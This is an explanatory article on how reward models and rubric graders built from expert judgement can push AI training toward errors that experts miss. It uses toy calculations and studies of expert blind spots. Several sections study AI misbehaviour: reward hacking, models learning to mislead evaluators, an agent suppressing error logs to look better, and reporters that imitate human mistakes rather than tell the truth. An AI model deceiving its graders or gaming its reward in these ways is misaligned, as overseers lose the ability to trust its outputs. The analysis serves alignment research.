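# Whether training AI against expert graders removes errors or moves them to what experts miss

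## How expert judgement becomes a training reward

Developers train AI language models in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The developer then trains it to give answers that people approve of. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge sample answers, the developer turns their judgements into a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Almost anyone can judge everyday chat, but for medicine, law or mathematics, developers increasingly pay experts, reasonably expecting them to catch mistakes that an untrained grader would let through. Experts still miss some mistakes, and training can make the wrong answers they approve more common.

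MedExpert is a dataset of chatbot answers that medical experts check for factual errors. One answer made a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a procedure in which a doctor draws a sample of the fluid around a fetus. The expert who labelled the answer did not mark the claim as wrong. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) sent disputed passages from the dataset to additional medical experts, who judged this claim an error. Cecil and Freedman thought it could do harm. If a developer had trained a model on the original labels, the claim would have counted as approved, and training would have pushed the model towards more claims like it.

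In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong labels affect a model when they are used as rewards. They trained two identical copies of a small model to compute medical risk scores from patient notes. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels of a public benchmark, the other for matching labels that the researchers had recomputed with a newer AI system. The test was 50 cases that physicians worked out independently, drawn from those where the two sets of labels disagreed most. Both copies began at 28% correct. The copy trained on recomputed labels reached 51.9%, and the copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4%. Training on the original labels still improved the model, but by less than half as much. Those labels came from GPT-4 and some scripts, not from physicians, so the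 experiment shows the effect of wrong rewards but does not measure how often physicians supply them.

### From a judgement to a score

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the RLHF pipeline into four steps. First, annotators rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer merges the rankings if there are several. Third, the developer uses the merged rankings to build another model that can score any output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the original model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning something that gives each possible answer with a certain probability.

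Experts most often give their judgement by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. *ProMedical*, a 2026 paper on training medical models, notes that comparisons avoid the problem of one doctor's 4 out of 5 being another doctor's 3, but don't record how much better the winner was or why. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer only has to beat the alternatives shown. If both answers are wrong, an expert who correctly picks the better one still passes on a wrong answer as the preferred one.

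Training needs scores for far more answers than any expert could read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the expert's choices. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

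P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if the experts' choices happen to go along with a surface cue, such as a confident tone or a citation, rewarding the cue will fit the data just as well as rewarding correctness.

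A second option is to have the expert mark answers right or wrong, or supply the correct answer, so that a program can do the comparing. That suits a risk score or a sum. It suits a page of advice to a worried parent much less well, and for such material developers have turned to rubrics: weighted lists of criteria, one list per question. An automated grader called a verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

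reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring sign)

A hypothetical rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for listing the warning signs that call for emergency care, 3 for asking the child's age and 4 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that lists the warning signs, doesn't ask the age and leaves out aspirin scores (5 + 4) / 12, or 0.75. If the answer also included a dangerously wrong dose of another medicine, it would still score 0.75, because no criterion covers doses. The physician who wrote the rubric might have spotted the wrong dose at once, but in this arrangement she never reads the answer.

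The last step is the same for every kind of reward. The policy generates several answers to a question, the reward model or verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats over thousands of questions.

Experts are usually absent during training. For example, the training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. A Gemini model applied the criteria, and the judging for all 50 training steps cost roughly $12, which is too little to pay experts to read the responses.

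### How much expert judgement developers buy

Coyne argues that annotators supply evidence on questions of fact, and that their credentials matter for the same reason a witness's do. For questions about what the public finds offensive, a representative crowd may serve better. Developers' spending suggests that they agree. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) describes Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who grades medical answers through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Mercor's experts score answers using rubrics they wrote after consulting colleagues in their field, and the results go back into training. A PitchBook analyst put the market for such services at $17 billion or more.

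According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, Mercor's chief executive claims that the company has a network of over 100,000 experts and that demand is three to four times what it can supply. The company also says it pays over $4 million a day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

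*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature from 凤凰网, traces the demand for rubrics to chatbots that learned from ratings and got good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to use. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. A financial analysis has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write one. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then exhaustive lists of what made the answers ideal, spending several hours on each task.

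Most of these figures come from a company with a commercial interest in them, and they measure spending, not influence on the finished models. Lambert says that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, but that nobody outside the developers knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the newest ones. Expert attention is scarce, so developers use a limited amount of it to cover more data. Ye and colleagues observe that datasets labelled entirely by physicians tend to be small, which is why GPT-4 labelled a clinical benchmark.

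### Correctness, approval and reward

It helps to distinguish three quantities when training involves an expert, an imitation of the expert and a policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give each quantity its own symbol in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of models that misled time-limited evaluators.

- True correctness, *R\**, is what the developer wants: whether the answer is right.
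- Human approval, *R*^human, is the verdict of actual graders, with whatever time and knowledge they have.
- The training reward, *R*^train, is the number that the training algorithm receives, usually from a reward model or verifier.

Wen and colleagues treat the verdict of experts without a time limit, ideally several of them, as the usual way to establish true correctness. That works well enough for studying hurried graders, but not for studying expert graders, because an error that every expert approves would count as correct. True correctness has to mean that the answer is right, whoever approves it, and establishing that in practice takes an independent check such as a proof, a test or a later outcome.

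The gap between true correctness and human approval consists of the graders' own mistakes, as with the amniocentesis claim. Hiring better graders narrows this gap directly, which is what most people have in mind when they propose expert feedback.

The training reward differs from human approval wherever the model that imitates expert judgement makes mistakes, and a better expert does not automatically correct them. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a language-model judge graded answers to open exam questions under matching guidelines. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.649, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model's verdicts depended more on how much an answer's wording overlapped with the reference answer and often missed errors on points the reference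 did not cover.

This gap can occur even when the label is correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images, using a common set-up in which the reference answer is always preferred. The reference answers are short and structured, while the models' own answers are long, so training taught the model to match the length of the reference answers. It kept improving at the preference task while its medical accuracy stayed low.

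That result is an instance of reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes it as the exploitation of spurious correlations in the reward. Early language systems rewarded for overlapping words produced clumsy text that scored very well, but any reader could see the problem and discard the text. The main concern with expert graders is a hack that also fools the human. Wen and colleagues argue that such a hack is harder for training to find but does more damage, because nobody rejects the output.

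### What better graders might change

One prediction is that training against expert graders removes errors. If training can only exploit what graders fail to notice, then graders who notice more leave less to exploit, and a good enough grader leaves almost nothing. Ordinary clinical checking offers some support for this. The review *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes generated by speech recognition. But those reviewers were correcting finished notes, and no policy was adapting to them. The review also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

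The rival prediction, displacement, is that training shifts errors towards those graders miss. A stricter grader penalises familiar errors but not the ones the grader can't see, so the unseen errors make up a larger share of those that remain. Training may even favour them if they bring some advantage, such as a tidier argument or a more confident answer. Wen and colleagues report one hint of this, finding that the programs a model wrote after training contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

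Another possibility is that better grading makes every kind of failure less frequent without changing their relative proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues found roughly this when they replaced a weak verifier with a strong one. Unlike full removal, this would leave errors for further training to exploit, but it gives no reason to expect those errors to be especially well hidden, as displacement would.

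People arguing about displacement often conflate three claims: that undetected errors become a larger share of all errors, that undetected errors increase in number, and that the total number of errors increases. To see the difference, suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, and an expert grader approves every correct answer plus the wrong ones she fails to catch.

| | Errors she catches | Errors she misses | All errors | Missed share of errors | Approved answers that are wrong |
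|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 5.9% |
| Same mix, lower volume | 60 | 20 | 80 | 25% | 2.1% |
| Only the missed share rises | 30 | 50 | 80 | 62.5% | 5.2% |
| Missed errors also multiply | 30 | 90 | 120 | 75% | 9.3% |
| Total errors also rise | 30 | 190 | 220 | 86% | 19.6% |

When the share of errors that the expert misses rises but their number does not, she misses most of the remaining errors. The policy still makes fewer than half as many errors as before, and her approval is slightly more reliable than it was. Her approval becomes less reliable when the number of missed errors rises. Even then the policy may be more accurate overall, so a falling error count is not enough to tell whether expert approval has become less trustworthy.

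### Shared and expert-specific blind spots

The effect of replacing a novice grader with an expert also depends on whether both tend to approve the same kinds of error. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Even the inexperienced readers were radiologists, so the comparison doesn't cover laypeople. When graders share a blind spot, choosing more experienced ones may reduce the resulting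 errors without eliminating them.

An expert-specific blind spot is a kind of error that experts approve more often than novices do. Replacing novice graders with experts would therefore reward such errors more often. An expert who reads quickly and trusts her memory could well approve a detail that a student would look up. For example, a chatbot might give a drug dose that was standard until the guidelines changed. A doctor who learned the old dose would recognise it and read on, while a student who had never learned a dose would check and find the new one.

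Real cases are harder to interpret. Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers check chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. A single checker caught only about a fifth of the errors that stood after adjudication, and the rate was low in all three groups. Professional training evidently didn't ensure that checkers caught errors, but the low rates don't show whether the groups missed the same ones. The groups also worked under different conditions, since the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgements and the medical professionals were not asked to. The adjudicators disagreed with one another fairly often, and they saw earlier reviewers' comments before deciding. The professionals may also have considered some of the details they "missed" and thought them too trivial to flag.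 The obvious next test would be to give all three groups the same instructions.

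## What theory predicts when the grader is better but still imperfect

An invented example shows how much depends on which mistakes an expert makes. None of its numbers come from a study. Suppose a policy answers medical questions, and half of its answers are correct before training. Another 30% contain errors that experts usually catch, such as a drug from the wrong class, and the remaining 20% contain errors that experts usually miss, such as a dose that has gone out of date. "Caught" and "missed" refer to the experts throughout. Graders approve the three kinds of answer with these probabilities:

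| | Share before training | Novices approve | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Caught errors | 30% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Missed errors | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Experts correctly approve or reject 76% of answers, compared with 58% for novices. The whole improvement comes from the caught errors. Experts do exactly as badly as novices on the missed errors.

### Filtering without any learning

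The simplest way to use a grader is to keep only the answers she approves. Out of 100 answers, novices keep 82, of which 45 are correct, 21 contain errors of a kind experts usually catch, and 16 contain errors of a kind experts miss. Experts keep 64, of which 45 are correct, 3 contain the first kind of error, and 16 contain the second. Switching from novices to experts therefore lowers the share of approved answers with errors from 45% to 30%, but raises the share of those errors that are of the kind experts miss from 43% to 84%.

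The same 16 errors get through in both cases, so only their share has risen. Someone who inspected only the wrong answers that experts approved could easily conclude that expert grading causes subtle errors.

A developer who wants 1,000 approved answers for a training set will collect about 195 errors of the kind experts tend to miss if novices grade, and about 250 if experts do. Experts approve fewer answers, so the developer has to draw more to reach 1,000. But the expert-graded set will contain only about 47 errors of the kind experts tend to catch, compared with 256 in the novice-graded set, so most developers would gladly accept the trade.

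### What changes when the policy learns

When developers train a policy on graders' approval, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, partly to stop training from chasing the reward into strange territory. The quantity to maximise is then

average approval − β × drift, where drift = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of an answer *y* and π(y) is its new probability. Drift is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized, so a small β means strong optimization pressure.

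To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move helps, which means that the marginal gain, a(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1), must be the same for every answer, with a(y) standing for the approval probability. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(a(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(approval/β).

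With β = 0.2, correct answers get a weight of 0.5 × exp(4.5), or about 45.0. With novice graders, caught errors get 0.3 × exp(3.5), about 9.9, and missed errors get 0.2 × exp(4), about 10.9. Dividing the two error weights by the sum of all three gives a total error rate of 31.7%, down from 50%. With expert graders, the weight of caught errors falls to about 0.5 while the other two weights stay the same, and the total error rate falls to 20.2%.

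Missed errors make up 16.6% of all answers after novice training and 19.4% after expert training. Both figures are below the starting 20%, but the better grader leaves more missed errors. The ratio of correct answers to missed errors depends only on their starting shares and the gap between their approval rates, and it is about 4.1 to 1 with both graders. When experts nearly eliminate the caught errors, the probability this frees is divided between correct answers and missed errors in that same ratio, so about a fifth of it goes to missed errors. Displacement in number, and not only in share, can therefore happen without the policy learning anything about experts.

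### When total errors rise

The next case changes only the rate at which experts approve the missed errors, to 0.95, slightly above their rate for correct answers. This might happen if the policy states the old dose confidently but hedges its correct answers. Experts still give the right verdict 73% of the time, far more often than novices, but the missed errors are now an expert-specific blind spot. With β = 0.2, total errors come to 34.4%, worse than the 31.7% with novice graders. The table gives total errors as a percentage of all answers, with missed errors in brackets.

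| | Novices | Experts, missed errors at 0.80 | Experts, missed errors at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 (20.0) | 50.0 (20.0) | 50.0 (20.0) |
| β = 0.5 | 42.2 (18.9) | 31.0 (22.6) | 36.0 (28.3) |
| β = 0.2 | 31.7 (16.6) | 20.2 (19.4) | 34.4 (33.7) |
| β = 0.1 | 18.6 (12.0) | 12.8 (12.8) | 39.7 (39.7) |
| β = 0.05 | 6.1 (5.1) | 5.1 (5.1) | 52.1 (52.1) |
| β = 0.02 | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.3 (0.3) | 83.0 (83.0) |

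Even the sloppy novices produce an almost error-free policy if training pushes hard enough, because they approve correct answers slightly more often than anything else. With the experts in the last column, total errors fall to about 34% near β = 0.27 as training pressure increases, then climb, passing the starting level of 50% at about β = 0.055 and heading toward 100%. Experiments with automated graders have measured curves that improve and then reverse in this way. In the middle column, missed errors rise above their starting level at weak pressure, to 22.6%, because training removes caught errors faster than it raises the ratio of correct answers to missed errors.

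The formula implies that total errors end up above their starting level when the average of exp((a(e) − a(correct))/β) over the policy's original errors *e* is greater than 1. As pressure grows, this quantity shrinks towards zero for errors that score below correct answers and grows without limit for errors that score above them. Under strong enough pressure, total errors therefore rise if and only if the policy can reach an error that outscores correct answers, regardless of the grader's average accuracy.

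Averages can hide such errors. The 0.80 rate at which experts approve missed errors in the earlier example could be an average over two equally common types, one approved at 0.98 and the other at 0.62. The experts' overall accuracy would be the same, but at β = 0.05 total errors would be 49.8% instead of 5.1%, because training would shift output toward the type approved at 0.98.

An error overtakes correct answers only when its lead in approval exceeds β × ln(π₀(correct)/π₀(error)), so an error the policy almost never made before training needs either a large lead or strong training pressure (a small β) to overtake them. Training will also favour the correct answers experts like best, so if the policy can learn to state the new dose as crisply as the old one, correct answers may regain the lead. The formula treats each kind of answer as independent, but in a real network, training on one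 question changes the answers to others, for better or worse.

These problems don't arise if novices differ from experts only in making more random errors. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, define expertise as how reliably a teacher judges according to her own underlying preferences. In their model, a less expert teacher chooses more randomly but still picks the better of two options more often than not. They trained simulated agents on two control tasks, using four simulated teachers who each specialised in different situations. Sending each comparison to the most expert teacher, instead of a random one, raised the final score from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 on walking, though the pole-balancing results varied widely between runs. The algorithm was told which teacher was the expert, information that developers don't have. When graders differ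 only in random error, better graders help, and a developer could partly make up for worse ones by collecting more verdicts. But if the experts prefer the old dose, collecting more of their verdicts only reinforces that preference in training.

### Low average error can still be costly

The example has so far left out the reward model, which developers judge by its average error on a sample of answers. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues study whether a low average error ensures low regret, meaning that the trained policy's true performance falls little short of the best available. They show that a sufficiently low average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Penalising drift doesn't always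 prevent this.

Suppose the reward model in the invented example copies the experts perfectly, except on one odd kind of answer that makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output. Experts approve such answers at a rate of 0.1, but the reward model scores them 1.0. The average error is below 0.001, which would look excellent in any test. After training, the odd answers make up only about 0.3% of the policy's output if β = 0.2, but about 98% if β = 0.01.

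This result shows what can happen, but not how often. It still means that a developer can't infer a safe amount of training from a reward model's average accuracy alone. The sample used to measure accuracy has to include the kinds of answer that training will make common, and those may be too rare to show up before training.

Cheap feedback can still be useful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* considers fields such as medicine, education and law, where developers have a little expert data and could add plenty of less reliable data. It gives sufficient conditions under which adding the less reliable data provably reduces the amount of expert data needed to learn the right policy. These results concern how quickly a policy can learn from the expert data, so if the experts share a blind spot, the policy will also learn their mistakes sooner.

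### Graders who leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a reward that includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

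That need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable, so their main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact). Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, optimizing the incomplete reward eventually drives the person's overall utility below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes.

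Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7 (starting values made up for this example), and nothing can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 as the system reduces diversity and well-being to zero.

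If we read this as a theorem about rubrics, it applies to any rubric that leaves something out, including an expert's, even though an expert's rubric covers more than a novice's. But the theorem assumes that attributes compete, which is only sometimes true of medical answers. The hypothetical fever rubric in the previous section had no criterion for doses, but getting doses wrong doesn't help an answer list warning signs. When two attributes don't compete, training neglects the one left out but doesn't push against it. The theorem is more relevant to attributes that do compete, such as caveats and confidence, or thoroughness and brevity. It also assumes that optimization runs to its limit, whereas a drift penalty or early stopping can halt it while utility is still rising.

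Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes help. If the system can leave the attributes missing from the reward unchanged, gains in the reward become gains in utility. The other change is for the person to keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require. Each small step then increases utility, provided the system doesn't waste resources. This is a decent argument for having experts rewrite rubrics during training instead of once at the start. But the person in the model knows everything she values and just can't write it all down, whereas an expert who doesn't realise that a dose has changed wouldn't know to add dosing to the rubric.

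### Graders who see only part of what happened

Experts may also care about something they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a grader who observes part of what a system did and forms beliefs about the rest. She prefers whatever has the higher expected value under those beliefs, so training on her preferences maximises how good the work looks to her.

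They define two failures, each measured against the policy that is actually best. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads the grader to overestimate its work by more, so it looks better to her. In overjustification, the policy leads her to underestimate its work by less, but it performs worse as a result. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting going over last week's work with an adviser, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

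In one of their toy examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the grader reads only a log. If the log contains no message about a package, she can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. Training teaches the agent to hide errors unless her suspicion is above a certain level, in which case it learns to install the package without hiding errors. In the second example, a silent log can mean success, and too much suspicion is the problem. A grader who distrusts silence trains the agent to print long logs that she would rather not read. Simulated agents switched behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the second example.

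A good expert in this model has accurate beliefs about what she can't see, but she isn't necessarily strict. For example, a physician who assumed that every short answer hid a gap would teach the policy to pad its answers.

The theorem sorts failures into types but doesn't show how common they are. It assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the best-looking policy. When correct answers look best, as they do to experts who approve missed errors at a rate of 0.80, there is no failure to classify. If the experts instead approve missed errors at a rate of 0.95, the best-looking policy produces only missed errors, which is a clear case of deceptive inflation.

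A developer might try to correct for what the expert can't see. Lang and colleagues work out how much the expert's choices would reveal if the developer knew her beliefs exactly. Some differences in value never affect what the expert expects from anything she can observe, so no number of comparisons will reveal them. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her choices can't show how much she minds the suppression. In the logging example, no such ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues also tried a corrected training method in four toy settings where the ordinary method failed. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

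When nothing is ambiguous, small mistakes in the developer's description of the grader's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. But it is unclear whether anyone could write such a description for a cardiologist. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation, and suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter.

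### When evaluation encourages real improvement

Economists have long studied principal–agent problems, in which one party rewards another for work it can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing an AI system's reward as a closely related problem. Grading doesn't always lead to gaming, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when an evaluator can get the kind of effort she wants.

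Their main example is a student who divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. The teacher sees only the two scores. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 points to both. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test score, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework score. But an hour of study adds 4 points in total, so a teacher who weights the two scores equally gets a student who studies.

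If an hour of study added only 1 point to each score, the student could get the same scores from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes left over. No weighting of the two scores would then make study worthwhile.

In the general theorem, too, an evaluator can induce a given mix of effort exactly when no other mix takes less effort and does at least as well on every score. If any rule that never penalizes higher scores can induce that mix, a weighted sum of the scores can too. The total effort the agent has available doesn't affect whether the mix can be induced.

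For expert graders, this means that strictness matters less than the number of separate checks that only a correct answer can pass together. A made-up calculation can look tidy, but it is harder to make it also agree with the patient's results, the cited trial and the recommended dose. Each additional check makes faking harder, and at some point being right becomes the easiest way to pass. The change can be abrupt, because below that point reweighting the checks achieves nothing. If one trick, such as an authoritative citation, satisfies every check, the expert needs to add a check that the trick fails.

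The model assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort turns into scores, which is roughly what an expert with a blind spot doesn't know. A policy also has no effort to divide up, and the nearest equivalent is how readily training finds each behaviour. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) suggests that this may matter more than the grader does. In its model, the relative difficulty and effectiveness of manipulation and improvement determine the general pattern of behaviour, and a different classifier only shifts the points at which people switch. People just short of the pass mark gamble on manipulation. If this carries over to AI training, raising the standard for approval wouldn't by itself change much. An expert would have to make tricks fail more often, or the developer would have to make correct answers easier to produce.

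Repeated evaluation may help an imperfect grader encourage real improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a multi-round version of the classroom model by Harris and colleagues. Real improvement carries over from one round to the next and gaming doesn't, which widens the range of good behaviour that an evaluator can encourage. Training over thousands of questions is somewhat similar. Knowing pharmacology helps with many questions, while a trick that suits one physician's habits helps with few, although some tricks, such as a confident tone, carry over to every question.

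### The informal argument for displacement, and a reply

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue less formally for displacement in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by what a camera will show, but some plans tamper with the camera. The developers therefore train part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer.

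Two different reporters would do well on this data. A direct translator gives the answer the model has worked out. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they score equally there. Where people make mistakes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores higher.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels, and each still leaves room for a reporter that imitates the improved labeller. A person could devise the tampering herself and then label the result, since she knows what she did. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. AI assistants could then teach the labellers new science. A reporter could still imitate the best-informed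 human this process produces, and it would go wrong on tampering that exploits something such a human doesn't understand. With each improvement in the labels, the remaining mistakes become fewer but harder to see.

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* applied similar reasoning to ordinary safety training in 2022. When developers in her scenario notice bad behaviour, they change the data or the reward, retrain the model and test it again. She expects this to eliminate the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for. But human judgement has systematic errors, so deceiving the graders sometimes earns more reward than honesty, and penalising the deceptions they catch doesn't discourage the ones they miss. Her argument assumes a very capable model with a detailed understanding of its graders' psychology, and a developer who takes only basic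 precautions. She also co-wrote the report on the vault, so the two arguments aren't independent.

Both works describe a way training can go wrong, but neither measures how often it does. Christiano and colleagues say they want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can think of one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. If the labels contain no mistakes, they claim only that the two reporters score the same and that it isn't obvious which one training would find.

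One counterargument is that being correct may be easier to learn than modelling an expert's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the model already has to understand a situation to predict it. To copy a medical expert exactly, a policy has to learn medicine and also what she learned, what she skims and what she forgets. Most of her approvals follow one rule, which is to approve correct answers, and her mistakes are exceptions to it. If those exceptions are irregular, learning them takes a lot of training and adds little reward.

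This reply has two difficulties. The first is that imitating a person can be the simpler task. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which collects proposed solutions to the vault problem, considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample was a reporter that picks at random among the situations a human would consider possible, so its answers are varied but not honest. Something similar could happen in medicine, where an expert may follow a short textbook rule although the truth depends on complicated physiology.

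The other difficulty is that a policy can learn errors that experts miss without modeling the experts. In the invented example, training raised the probability of whatever experts approved. For training to reinforce the error, the policy only had to make it occasionally and receive slightly more reward when it did.

How far the reply succeeds depends mostly on how regular the experts' mistakes are. A tired physician who overlooks a wrong dose in one answer and catches it in the next adds noise, which a policy can't learn much from. But if most of a profession still believes in an outdated dose, the policy can learn it as easily as the new one, and its pre-training text may well contain the outdated dose more often.

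## What experts miss when nobody is optimizing against them

Training can only move errors towards expert-specific blind spots if experts have some. Psychologists have looked for these by altering material and showing it to people with different amounts of expertise. The material was not optimized against the people judging it, so the results describe blind spots that exist before any training starts. To show that a blind spot is specific to experts, a study must find that novices doing the same task miss the error less often, and very few studies have found this.

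### Cues that experts resist

Expertise protects people from some surface cues. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also said that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which doesn't help explain it.

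In the original study summarised by Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect*, 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they contained neuroscience. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was added. Training on the novices' ratings would therefore reward a model for adding neuroscience to bad explanations, while training on the experts' ratings would not.

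Väth and colleagues then ran their own version with 430 people, from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Each person rated up to four explanations from −3 to 3. Again, the neuroscience mostly impressed people with less expertise. But good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap didn't grow significantly with expertise. Some experts with years in academia gave a 2 or a 3 to an explanation that only restated the finding. In an earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap. On this evidence, expertise helps people resist irrelevant jargon more reliably than it helps them notice that an explanation is empty.

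The novices' weakness may itself be small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments and 13,800 participants that found a mild effect on laypeople. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three experiments that failed to reproduce a related effect, in which an explanation is more appealing when it includes irrelevant jargon from another science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. Over many years of a lecture course, Väth and colleagues also found that 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the good explanation of the curse of knowledge lower when it came with neuroscience. This pattern settled only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason for caution about results from 48 experts.

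In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested a different irrelevant addition, an equation. He paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added a sentence from an unrelated paper with an equation that made no sense in its new setting.

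The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher than the other one. The 31 people with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 16 people had medical degrees, too few to say much about.

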